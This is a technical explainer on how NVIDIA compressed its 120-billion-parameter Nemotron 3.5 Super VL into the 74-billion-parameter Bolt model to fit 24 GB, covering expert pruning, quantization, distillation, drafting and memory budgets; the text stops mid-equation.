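# NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B: how a 120-billion-parameter model was compressed to run in 24 GB, and how to run and judge it

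## What NVIDIA released, and the terms needed to follow it

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B (Bolt) is a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA. It accepts text, images and video and replies in text. NVIDIA released it on 15 October 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own hardware. Bolt is a cut-down version of a larger model released the same day, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B-A12B (Super VL). The design started from the requirement that the text part fit in 24 GB of memory, with room for a context of 128K tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the context is the text that the model can process at one time.

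### The October releases

In *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems*, Dotson (2026) described a launch of three models for different kinds of machine. Super VL is for company servers. Bolt is for workstations and PCs, where a user might hand over everyday jobs such as writing and debugging code without sending anything to the cloud. The third model, Bolt E4B, was not yet out when the article appeared, and NVIDIA published it on 23 October.

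Bolt E4B shares Bolt's name but was built from a different model, so a test result for one is not evidence about the other. NVIDIA (2026) started from Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and added its own post-training, the late stage of training in which a model learns skills like following instructions and calling tools. The result needs about 4 GB, and NVIDIA markets it for voice assistants, game characters and robots.

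NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), lists Bolt's intended uses as reasoning, tool calling, web browsing and terminal work, which are all things an agent does. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps. The model requests a search or types a command, reads the result, and picks the next step. Agents produce many tokens and build up long contexts, so speed and memory matter more for them than for ordinary chat. NVIDIA designed Bolt for RTX Spark and DGX Spark, its platforms for laptops and small workstations, and wants the model to leave room on them for the user's other applications.

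NVIDIA published five checkpoints, that is, five saved sets of weights:

| Checkpoint | Contents |
|---|---|
| BF16 | Bolt with 16-bit weights, about 148 GB |
| 24GB | Bolt with its experts at about two bits per weight, about 22 GB, in Hugging Face format |
| 24GB GGUF | The two-bit model in the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal machines |
| LiLiCorr drafter | A small helper model that speeds up the two-bit version, in Hugging Face format |
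| LiLiCorr drafter GGUF | The helper model in llama.cpp's format |

Someone with a single graphics card will mostly care about the two GGUF files. Unsloth's repackaged copy of the model, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, is tagged with the OpenMDW 1.1 licence.

NVIDIA, a chipmaker, plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models that it gives away. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, connects the plan with the rise of Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, a shift that could affect NVIDIA's business. Catanzaro gave the company's own explanation in *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation*, citing broader access to AI and American innovation.

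### Where Bolt comes from

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family on 15 December 2025 in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, and released Nano immediately. Nemotron 3 Super, a text model with about 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, followed in March 2026. In August 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that it describes as lightweight and lists under text generation. Bolt is not derived from Lightning, although both are small models in the 3.5 generation.

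Bolt's parent is Super VL, the October model, in which NVIDIA (2026) combined reasoning and tool use with the reading of images, documents and video, so a team no longer needs a separate vision model. Bolt's technical report gives Super VL the same layer counts and widths as the March model, including 512 experts in each expert layer. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on the March model, therefore explains most of how Bolt works inside. Dotson credits part of Super VL's speed to "a new architecture", which may overstate the change.

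The next generation is already on the calendar. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027, with another architecture.

### Parameters, bits and experts

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers adjusted during training. The model turns input into output by multiplying and adding with these numbers. A computer has to store all of them, and the space they take depends on how many bits are used for each. In the 16-bit format called BF16, a parameter takes two bytes, so Bolt's 74 billion parameters take 148 GB. At 2.0625 bits each, they would take about 19 GB. The actual size is about 22 GB because some layers use more bits per parameter.

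The name "74B-A9B" contains two sizes because Bolt is a mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer instead holds many small sub-networks, called routed experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few with the highest scores run. In a toy layer with four experts and a router that picks two, the scores for the token "bank" might be 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.25. The layer would then run the second and fourth experts and add their outputs in proportion to their scores. The router may pick different experts for the next token.

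Super VL has 512 routed experts in each of its 40 expert layers and runs 22 of them per token. The number of routed experts run per token in a layer is called top-K. Bolt has between 240 and 496 routed experts, depending on the layer, and a top-K of 9. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token.

Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, about 9 billion in Bolt. The rest must also be in memory because the router may select them for a later token. The total parameter count therefore determines whether Bolt fits on a machine, while the active count strongly affects how fast it runs. When a model serves one user at a time, the slow part is usually fetching expert weights from memory, as NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3 Super*. A token that needs fewer weights is therefore processed faster.

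### LatentMoE

Super VL and Bolt use an unusual expert design from *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). It makes the experts narrower and uses more of them, to get more accuracy from each parameter and each arithmetic operation.

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. A standard expert takes in the whole vector. If its inner width is 2,688, as in Super VL, its first matrix has 4,096 × 2,688 entries, or about 11 million. A LatentMoE layer first multiplies the vector by a matrix that shortens it to 1,024 numbers. The experts work on this shorter vector, and a second matrix expands their combined result back to 4,096 numbers. Each expert's first matrix now has 1,024 × 2,688 entries, or about 2.75 million, a quarter as many. The designers use this reduction to include roughly four times as many experts and run roughly four times as many per token.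 The router and the shared expert still use the full 4,096 numbers.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper on the family, compares a standard model that has 128 experts and runs 6 with a LatentMoE model that has 512 and runs 22. Both have about 73 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and were trained on a trillion tokens with identical settings. The LatentMoE model scored higher on all five measures. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, it scored 52.87%, compared with 48.30% for the standard model. The difference was much smaller on a group of common-sense tests, at 82.10% compared with 81.73%. The comparison covers only one pair of models and comes from the company that designed the method, but it is a fair test of the idea because size and training were held equal.

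Nearly all the parameters in Super VL, Bolt's parent, are in its experts. Each expert has two matrices of 2.75 million entries, so 512 experts in each of 40 layers add up to about 113 billion of the model's 120 billion parameters. Making the model much smaller therefore requires cutting the experts.

NVIDIA's design rule for LatentMoE is that quality depends on K × m, the number of experts that run times the inner width of each, so a designer should reduce neither. Bolt reduces both. K drops from 22 to 9, and the width drops from 2,688 to somewhere between 1,536 and 2,560, which leaves Bolt's layers with only 23% to 39% of the parent's K × m. By NVIDIA's own reasoning, this should lower quality, and much of the training after the cut is there to recover what was lost.

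### Attention, the KV cache and Mamba-2

Expert layers process each token separately, so Bolt uses two other types of layer to carry information between tokens.

Attention is the older type. In "the key to the old cupboard was rusty", a model has to connect "rusty" with "key" rather than with the nearer word "cupboard". An attention layer does this by computing a query vector for the current token and comparing it with a key vector for each earlier token. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value vector the layer takes in. The same keys and values are needed again for every later token, so the program stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token of context.

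Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, worked out the size of the cache for Bolt. Only 8 of its 88 layers are attention layers. Each of them stores two keys and two values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers at two bytes apiece:

$$8 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 8{,}192 \text{ bytes per token}$$

At 131,072 tokens (the exact value of "128K"), this comes to a cache of 1,024 MiB, the same figure that the software on Bartlett's machine reported. If all 88 layers were attention layers of this kind, the cache would be eleven times as large and take about 11 GiB of the card's 24 GiB.

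Of the remaining layers, forty are Mamba-2 layers and forty are expert layers. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, rather than a list of them, and updates it as each token arrives. With the dimensions NVIDIA gives for Nemotron 3 Super, the summary is 128 × 64 × 128 numbers per layer, a little over a million, regardless of the text's length. Bartlett measured 164.69 MiB for all of Bolt's Mamba layers together, at both 32K and 128K of context.

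A summary of limited size cannot hold every detail of the text. If a user asks for a part number from page 3 of a long manual, the summary may no longer contain it. NVIDIA therefore keeps a few attention layers, spread through the stack as "anchors", where any token can draw directly on any earlier one.

### The two meanings of "hybrid"

NVIDIA calls Bolt a hybrid model because it mixes Mamba and attention layers. Elsewhere, "hybrid" often has an unrelated meaning: a model whose reasoning the user can switch on or off. Unsloth's guide to running the model at home, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, uses both senses, with "hybrid reasoning" in one paragraph and "Hybrid LatentMoE" in the next.

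Reasoning here means that the model writes out its working before it answers. This tends to help with hard problems, but the user waits longer for the answer. With reasoning off, the model answers directly, which is how Bartlett ran Bolt in a test that only required sorting short requests into categories. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* also describes a middle option for the Nemotron 3 models, in which the user sets a maximum number of tokens for the working. When the model reaches that limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the working, and the model has to answer from what it has so far.

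The two senses are technically unrelated. Both Mamba hybrids and models built entirely from attention layers can come with or without a reasoning switch.

### Distillation

After cutting a model down, its makers have to train it again. Ordinary training text gives only one correct continuation at each point. From "she poured the tea into the cup", the model learns that "cup" came next, but not that "mug" would have been nearly as good. Knowledge distillation adds that information. A larger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token in the same text, and the smaller model, the student, learns to match those probabilities.

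To measure the mismatch while it compressed Bolt, NVIDIA used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to token $v$. If the teacher assigns 0.7 to "cup", 0.2 to "pot" and 0.1 to "mug", and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $D$ is about 0.085. $D$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

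NVIDIA used distillation twice in making Bolt. Super VL was the teacher while NVIDIA cut the model from 120 to 74 billion parameters. Later, 16-bit versions of Bolt served as teachers for the two-bit version, with a different measure of the mismatch between teacher and student.

### Quantization

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, and so less precisely. Bolt's Mamba layers, for example, use a format called NVFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits. Four bits allow sixteen patterns, which stand for values such as 0.5, 2, 3 and 4 and their negatives. Each group of sixteen neighbouring weights shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the group. If the scale is 0.04 and the original weight is 0.13, the program divides 0.13 by 0.04 to get 3.25, stores the nearest available value, 3, and later reads the weight back as 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, a permanent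 error of 0.01. The shared scale takes 8 bits, or half a bit per weight, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per weight in practice.

Bolt's experts use less than half of that, 2.0625 bits per weight, in a format called IQ2_XXS. Errors at this level are large, and NVIDIA describes the step as "lossy by design". It is betting that a large model stored at low precision will outperform a smaller model stored at higher precision in the same number of gigabytes. To limit the loss, NVIDIA used quantization-aware distillation (QAD), in which the student trains with its weights already at low precision, so it learns to compensate for the errors.

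### Drafting

A language model normally produces one token per pass, and the machine must read the active weights from memory each time. Drafting can produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model called the drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. When only one person is using the machine, reading the weights takes most of the time, so checking a few tokens takes nearly the same time as producing one.

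Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the drafter proposes "mat and fell asleep". The main model also predicts "mat" and "and", but then predicts "looked" instead of "fell". It keeps the two matching tokens, adds "looked", and discards the rest, so one pass yields three tokens. The average number of tokens per pass is called the acceptance length. Because the main model determines every final token, a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse.

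Nemotron 3 Super had a built-in drafter, made of extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. When drafting seven tokens per pass, it reached an average acceptance length of 3.45 on SPEED-Bench, a set of prompts for testing drafters. For Bolt, NVIDIA used the LiLiCorr method to train a separate drafter with 1.13 billion parameters. The last two of the five checkpoints contain this drafter.

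## How to work out what fits in 24 GB

Before cutting anything from Super VL, NVIDIA decided that everything involved in generating text had to take less than 24 GB, with one person using the model at a time and a context of up to 131,072 tokens. That limit determined how many experts to keep and how many bits to use for each weight.

NVIDIA had designed models this way before. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter model whose weights, at roughly four bits each, would take 29.5 GiB of the 32 GiB on an RTX 5090 graphics card. (A GiB is slightly larger than a GB.) That would leave only 2.5 GiB for everything else, so NVIDIA cut the model to 47 billion parameters to make room for longer contexts. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model designed for an A10G card with 22 GiB. The original model's 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 22.4 GiB, more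 than the card holds. NVIDIA cut it to 9 billion parameters, which reduced the weights to less than 17 GiB and left room for a 128K context.

Bolt started much further from its target. At 16 bits per weight, Super VL's 120 billion parameters take about 240 GB, ten times the limit.

### The memory budget, line by line

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* gives NVIDIA's estimate of the size of each part. The table below adds approximate weight counts, calculated from those sizes and the layer dimensions.

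| Part | Bits per value | Weights (billions) | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2.0625 | 66.1 | 17.05 |
| Shared experts | 2.0625 | 1.76 | 0.45 |
| Mamba input and output matrices | 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.47 |
| LatentMoE shortening and expanding matrices | 8.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Attention matrices | 8.5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Token embedding | 8.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Output layer | 8.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
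| Expert routers | 32 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Mamba convolutions | 32 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All weights | | 74.0 | 22.01 |
| Mamba state | 16 | | 0.08 |
| KV cache | 8 | | 0.54 |
| Activation buffer | 8.5 | | 0.25 |
| Weights, caches and activations | | | 22.87 |
| Drafter | 4.5 and 16 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| Total for text | | | 23.83 |
| Vision encoder and projector (not in the total) | 16 | 0.84 | 1.68 |

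The routed experts hold 89% of the parameters but take up only 77% of the memory used for weights, because NVIDIA stores them at the lowest precision. A weight in a Mamba layer takes more than twice as much memory as a weight in an expert. The routers use the most memory per weight, at 32 bits, but they are so small that they add little to the total.

The token embedding is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its starting vector of 4,096 numbers. The output layer turns the final vector into a score for every token. Some models use one matrix for both. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes two separate matrices, and Bolt also stores both, at 0.57 GB each.

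The embedding's size depends on which copy of the model a user has. According to Unsloth, the official file kept the embedding at 32 bits per weight. At that precision, the embedding would take 2.15 GB and bring the weights to 23.6 GB, the size Unsloth lists for this version. But the official file that Bartlett tested was 22.02 GB, which agrees with NVIDIA's estimate. NVIDIA may have replaced the file between the two reports. The larger embedding would raise the total from 23.83 to about 25.4 GB, so anyone with little memory to spare may want to check the file size before downloading.

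Caches and activations add 0.87 GB. The activation buffer temporarily holds each layer's intermediate results. NVIDIA's estimate assumes that the Mamba layers process a long prompt in pieces of 8,192 tokens, so the buffer never has to hold results for all 131,072 tokens at once.

This total is for a single user. Two conversations can share the weights, but each needs its own KV cache and Mamba state. A second conversation at full length would add about 0.62 GB and push the total past 24 GB.

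With the drafter included, 0.17 GB remains. That is a small margin for an estimate, and the drafter may need more memory than the estimate allows. Unsloth ships a different drafter with Bolt, in an 833 MB file, and advises users to allow 1 to 2 GB for it. Without a drafter, 1.13 GB remains, but output is slower.

The 24 GB target does not include vision. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and the projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. Together they take another 1.68 GB, which brings the total to 25.51 GB.

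### Why the long context costs so little

At two bytes per number, Bolt's KV cache grows by 8,192 bytes per token, as Bartlett calculated. NVIDIA's budget stores each number in one byte, which halves the growth. A full context then takes:

$$4{,}096 \text{ bytes} \times 131{,}072 = 536{,}870{,}912 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.54 \text{ GB}$$

Storing the cache at 16 bits per number instead of 8 would double its size to 1.07 GB and raise NVIDIA's total to 24.37 GB. The 8-bit cache is therefore necessary to meet the 24 GB target with the drafter loaded.

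If all 88 layers used attention, the 8-bit cache would take 5.9 GB, and the weights and cache together would take almost 28 GB, not counting any drafter or activation buffer.

The small number of key-value heads also keeps the cache small. A head is one of several parallel comparisons that an attention layer makes. Each attention layer in *Nemotron 3 Super* has 32 query heads that share 2 key-value heads, and Bolt kept this arrangement. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache for the 8 layers would be sixteen times as large, about 8.6 GB.

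Shortening the context frees little memory. Each token takes 4,096 bytes, so cutting the context from 131,072 tokens to 32,768 saves only 0.40 GB. On a model with attention in every layer, the same cut could free enough memory for the model to fit.

The Mamba layers avoid the growing cost because they overwrite their summary of the text, called the state. Simplified to a single grid of numbers, the update for each token is:

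$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + x_t b_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_{t-1}$ is the old state, $a_t$ controls how much of it is kept, and $x_t b_t^{\top}$ is a grid of the same shape as the state, computed from the new token. The layer overwrites $S_{t-1}$ with $S_t$, so the state stays the same size.

At two bytes per number, the state takes 84 MB across 40 layers of 1,048,576 numbers each, which matches the 0.08 GB in NVIDIA's estimate. Bartlett measured 164.69 MiB, about twice that. Four bytes per number would give 160 MiB, so llama.cpp probably stored the state at 32 bits. The extra 0.09 GB uses up about half of NVIDIA's 0.17 GB margin.

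### Why NVIDIA had to both cut and quantize

NVIDIA could have tried to reach 24 GB by storing all of Super VL at very low precision, or by cutting the model and storing the rest at the more usual 4 bits. It did not publish memory figures for these alternatives, but you can calculate them from the layer sizes.

Super VL's routed experts hold about 112.7 billion weights. At 2.0625 bits each, they would take 29.1 GB and exceed the limit on their own.

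| Routed experts only | At 2.0625 bits | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Super VL, 112.7 billion weights | 29.1 GB | 63.4 GB |
| Bolt, 66.1 billion weights | 17.05 GB | 37.2 GB |

Cutting parameters without the extreme quantization would exceed 24 GB by more. Bolt's routed experts would take 37.2 GB at 4.5 bits, the precision of its Mamba layers, and the shared experts would bring this to about 38 GB.

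The same arithmetic shows how far NVIDIA would have had to take either method on its own. In NVIDIA's text total, everything except the routed experts takes 6.78 GB, which leaves 17.22 GB for the experts. To fit all of Super VL's routed experts into that space, NVIDIA would have had to store them at about 1.2 bits per weight. To keep them at 4.5 bits, it would have had to cut them to about 31 billion weights, or 27% of the parent's, whereas Bolt keeps 59%.

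Lowering the number of experts that run per token from 22 to 9 does not help the model fit in 24 GB, because every expert still has to be in memory.

### Decimal gigabytes and the size of a graphics card

NVIDIA's estimate uses decimal gigabytes, in which 1 GB is exactly 1,000,000,000 bytes. The KV cache confirms this, since 536,870,912 bytes are 0.54 decimal GB. Graphics memory comes in binary units. One GiB is 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, or 1,073,741,824, about 7% more than a decimal GB. Sellers nevertheless write "24 GB" on a card that holds 24 GiB:

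$$24 \times 1{,}073{,}741{,}824 \text{ bytes} \approx 25.77 \text{ GB}$$

Bolt's text total of 23.83 GB equals 22.19 GiB, so a card with 24 GiB leaves a margin of 1.94 GB rather than 0.17 GB. On the RTX 3090 that Bartlett used, only 24,122 MiB (25.29 GB) of the 24,576 MiB was available to llama.cpp. That reduces the practical margin to about 1.46 GB, which is enough for a 16-bit KV cache.

Adding vision brings the total to 25.51 GB, which no longer fits. It is below the card's nominal 25.77 GB but above the 25.29 GB that llama.cpp could use. Leaving out the drafter reduces the total to 24.55 GB, which fits with about 0.7 GB to spare. The vision encoder's working memory, which NVIDIA's estimate doesn't list, will use part of that margin, and each image also takes up some of the context.

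Keeping the embedding in the computer's ordinary memory may also make room on the card. The program probably did this in Bartlett's run, where the weights on the card took 21.44 GB, which is NVIDIA's figure for all weights minus the 0.57 GB embedding. If so, text, drafter and vision together would need about 24.9 GB on the card. That is close enough to the limit that a user should test it with real images before relying on it.

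These margins matter less on the machines NVIDIA had in mind. It ran its speed tests on an RTX Spark laptop with 128 GB of memory, which has ample room for another 1.68 GB for vision. The 24 GB target on such a laptop limits how much memory Bolt takes from the user's other applications.

### Turning gigabytes into a parameter count

NVIDIA chose the number and width of the experts in each layer with an automated search that needs a size target while it runs. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying method, which accepts a target in parameters, memory, latency or throughput. For Bolt, NVIDIA converted the memory limit into a total number of parameters, $b$.

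NVIDIA did not publish the value of $b$, but the memory estimate allows a reconstruction. Starting from the 17.22 GB left for routed experts:

$$\frac{17.22 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \times 8}{2.0625 \text{ bits}} \approx 66.8 \text{ billion weights}$$

The rest of the model has about 7.9 billion weights, so the largest model that fits has roughly 74.7 billion. The finished Bolt has 74.0 billion, which leaves 0.17 GB unused.

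Parameter count can stand in for memory here because the search changes only the routed experts, whose weights all use the same format. Removing a billion of these weights always frees about 0.26 GB. Removing an expert also removes its row of 4,096 numbers from the router, but that row takes 16 kilobytes, compared with about a megabyte for the expert. If the search could also shrink the Mamba layers, two models with the same number of parameters could need different amounts of memory, because a billion Mamba weights take 0.56 GB.

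Mixed formats can make a simple size estimate too low. Taghibakhshi and colleagues compressed a 30-billion-parameter model that takes 58.9 GB at 16 bits. At 4.5 bits throughout, it would take about 16.6 GB, but they measured 18.7 GB because they had kept the attention layers and some of the Mamba layers at 16 bits.

For the earlier model in *Nemotron-H*, NVIDIA listed possible combinations of layers and widths, computed the memory each would need with a context of one million tokens, and kept the roughly 400 that needed less than 31.7 GiB. A parameter count would not have been enough to compare their memory use, because the candidates had different numbers of attention layers and therefore different KV cache sizes. The candidates for Bolt all have 8 attention layers and the same cache size.

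The search for Bolt applied no size penalty to models within 5% of the target, which was near 74.7 billion parameters. That 5% is about 3.7 billion parameters, or 0.96 GB at two bits, as much as the whole drafter. A model at the upper end of the range would have exceeded the 24 GB limit, so the search could guarantee a fit only if NVIDIA had set $b$ well below the maximum.

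## How the 120-billion-parameter parent was cut to 74 billion

NVIDIA removed about 46.6 billion parameters from Super VL to make Bolt, nearly all of them from the routed experts. A cut does more damage in some layers than in others, so instead of shrinking all 40 expert layers by the same share, NVIDIA used Star Elastic, its own compression method, which searches for a separate expert count and width for each layer while the model trains.

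NVIDIA could not have built and tested every combination. The finished model uses five expert counts and four widths, and those sizes alone give 20 options per layer, or about $10^{52}$ possible models over 40 layers.

### Ranking the experts

Star Elastic first ranks the experts in each layer, so that a smaller layer keeps the most useful ones. The score it uses, REAP, comes from *REAP the Experts* by Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the chip maker Cerebras. For expert $j$, the score is:

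$$\text{REAP}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t\in A_j} r_{j,t}\,\lVert \mathbf{o}_{j,t}\rVert$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of tokens for which the layer picks expert $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of those tokens. For token $t$, $r_{j,t}$ is the weight the router gives the expert, and $\lVert \mathbf{o}_{j,t}\rVert$ is the length of the expert's output vector. The score is therefore the average size of what the expert adds to the layer's output.

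The average covers only the tokens that the expert processes, which protects specialists. Suppose one expert processes 1,000 tokens and adds 0.5 to each, while another processes 10 tokens and adds 6 to each. Ranking by total contribution would put the first expert ahead, 500 to 60. REAP ranks the second higher, 6 to 0.5, because removing it would do far more damage on the few tokens it processes.

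Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model from Alibaba, without retraining it. Its average on two coding benchmarks fell from 63.6% to 61.9% when they removed the experts with the lowest REAP scores, and to 1.0% when they removed the experts the model used least often. REAP lowered multiple-choice results more than coding results, from 75.0% to 69.2%. A simpler score that ignores the router's weights did better than REAP on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs. The model reached 53.6% with the simpler score and 52.2% with REAP.

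Merging similar experts would save as much memory as deleting some of them, but it worked less well for generating text. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, averaged 55.8% on coding when intact, 54.1% after REAP deleted half its experts, and at most 39.7% when merging halved the number instead. After a merge, the router can no longer weigh the two experts separately for each token and can only assign one weight to the pair.

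The ranking of experts depends heavily on the text used to compute it. When Lasby and colleagues ranked experts on general web text instead of code, several of the compressed models scored 0% on coding. NVIDIA ranked Super VL's experts on 8 million tokens, 70% from the parent's fine-tuning data and 30% from pretraining data. Since the parent uses 22 experts per token, each expert would process about 344,000 of those tokens on average.

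### Sorting the model without changing it

An expert's first matrix turns 1,024 numbers into 2,688, and its second matrix turns those back into 1,024. Each of the 2,688 numbers in between is a channel, and removing channels makes the expert narrower. Taghibakhshi and colleagues score channel $i$ by adding up the size of its values over the sample text:

$$F_i = \sum_{x}\left|\,(W_{\text{up}}\,x)_i\,\right|$$

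$W_{\text{up}}$ is the expert's first matrix. A channel whose value stays near zero gets a low score.

NVIDIA then sorted the experts and channels from most to least important. This does not change the model's output, because an expert's output is a sum over its channels:

$$f(x) = \sum_i d_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$$

Here $u_i$ is the row of the first matrix that computes channel $i$, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $d_i$ is the column of the second matrix that multiplies the channel's output. Moving $u_i$ and $d_i$ together changes only the order in which the terms are added. The same holds for whole experts, as long as each expert's row in the token router moves with it.

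After sorting, making a layer smaller just means keeping the first part of the list. Star Elastic represents each candidate size $c_j$ by a mask, a list of ones and zeros:

$$m_j[i] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \le c_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The masks are nested, so everything in a smaller version of the layer is also in the larger ones.

### Choosing the sizes during training

A small network that NVIDIA calls the architecture router sets the sizes. It is separate from the token router, which picks the experts for each token. One half of the network scores every candidate expert count in every layer, and the other half does the same for the widths. In the original method, the network's input specifies which of several target sizes to produce. Bolt had a single target, so the input never changed and the network worked much like a table of trainable scores.

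A layer can only have one width in the end, but training needs a choice that it can adjust gradually. Star Elastic therefore runs the layer with a weighted mixture of all the candidate masks. The weights come from a formula called Gumbel-softmax:

$$P_j = \frac{\exp\big((z_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((z_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the scaled score of candidate $j$, and $g_j$ is random noise, redrawn each time, that gives lower-scoring sizes a chance during the search. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the formula spreads the weight.

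Take a layer with three candidate widths, 1,536, 2,048 and 2,560. Suppose their scores are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 0.3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the weights come out at about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The layer multiplies each channel by the weighted mixture of the three masks:

| Channels | Mask for 1,536 | Mask for 2,048 | Mask for 2,560 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
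| 1,537 to 2,048 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2,049 to 2,560 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2,561 to 2,688 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If channels 2,049 to 2,560 help the student match its teacher, scaling them by more than 0.3 reduces the error, so training raises the score of the widest candidate. If they contribute little, the pressure to save parameters can lower that score. For the parameter count, the layer's current width is 0.2 × 1,536 + 0.5 × 2,048 + 0.3 × 2,560, or about 2,099 channels.

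Taghibakhshi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.05 during training. At 0.05, the scores and noise in this example would give the middle width more than 99.9% of the weight, effectively selecting it. For expert counts, they applied the mask inside the token router, where a zero lowers an expert's score to minus infinity so that the router sends it no tokens.

Two losses drive the search. The distillation loss is the KL divergence between the unmodified parent and the student, averaged over $N$ tokens of text, where $D_t$ is the divergence at token $t$:

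$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_t$$

On its own, this loss would favour the largest sizes. The budget loss compares the estimated parameter count $P$ with the target $b$ that NVIDIA derived from the memory limit:

$$\delta = \left|\frac{P}{b}-1\right|,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \delta\le 0.05\\ \delta & \text{if } \delta>0.05\end{cases}$$

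With a target of 75 billion parameters, an estimate of 90 billion gives a budget loss of 0.2, and an estimate of 78 billion gives a loss of 0. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}}$, and NVIDIA set $\lambda$ to 1.

The budget loss adjusts only the architecture router. The distillation loss adjusts both the router and the student's own weights, so the student adapts to smaller layers while the search compares them. Taghibakhshi and colleagues argue that this favours designs that recover well with training over those that perform best right after the cut. The argument is plausible, but *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* does not compare Bolt with a uniform cut to the same size, which would show how much the search improved the model.

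### The resulting architecture

| Property | Super VL | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba / expert / attention layers | 40 / 40 / 8 | 40 / 40 / 8 |
| Hidden width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Shortened vector that the experts work on | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Shared-expert width | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Routed experts per layer | 512 | 240, 304, 368, 432 or 496 |
| Routed-expert width | 2,688 | 1,536, 2,048, 2,304 or 2,560 |
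| Experts run per token (top-K) | 22 | 9 |

All experts within a layer have the same width. With the sizes in the table, a layer can keep 27% to 92% of its routed-expert weights, and the average over the model is 59%.

NVIDIA kept the hidden width at 4,096 so that the parent's vision component would still fit. Some evidence also supports keeping the number of layers unchanged. Taghibakhshi and colleagues removed 15% of the parameters from a 30-billion-parameter base model, Nemotron 3 Nano, once by narrowing its layers and once by removing whole layers. They then distilled each smaller model on 25 billion tokens. The narrowed model had an average score of 0.768 and the model with fewer layers 0.745, compared with 0.783 for the original.

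The main Star Elastic results are weaker evidence for Bolt than one might expect from the shared method. Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Nano so that models of 23 and 12 billion parameters could be extracted from the same file. A single run of 160 billion tokens produced all three. Their benchmark averages, from largest to smallest, were 74.94, 72.04 and 65.16, so the 23-billion model lost about 3 points and the 12-billion model almost 10.

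But those smaller models kept all 128 experts in every layer. They saved parameters by narrowing the hidden width and the experts, and they used the same sizes throughout because the software for running them could not handle widths that differed between layers. Bolt keeps the parent's hidden width, drops experts and varies the sizes by layer. The closest evidence for dropping experts comes from Lasby and colleagues, although they removed the same share from every layer.

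### Why 9 billion parameters are active instead of 12 billion

The number of active parameters fell because the model runs fewer experts per token and each expert is narrower. The layer dimensions show that running fewer experts accounts for much more of the reduction. Deleting experts does not reduce active parameters, because each token uses only K experts, however many the layer has.

The two matrices of a routed expert in the parent hold about 5.51 million weights. Over 40 layers, the active routed experts therefore hold:

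$$\begin{aligned}
\text{top-K of 22:}\quad & 40\times 22\times 5.51\text{ million} \approx 4.84\text{ billion}\\
\text{top-K of 9:}\quad & 40\times 9\times 5.51\text{ million} \approx 1.98\text{ billion}
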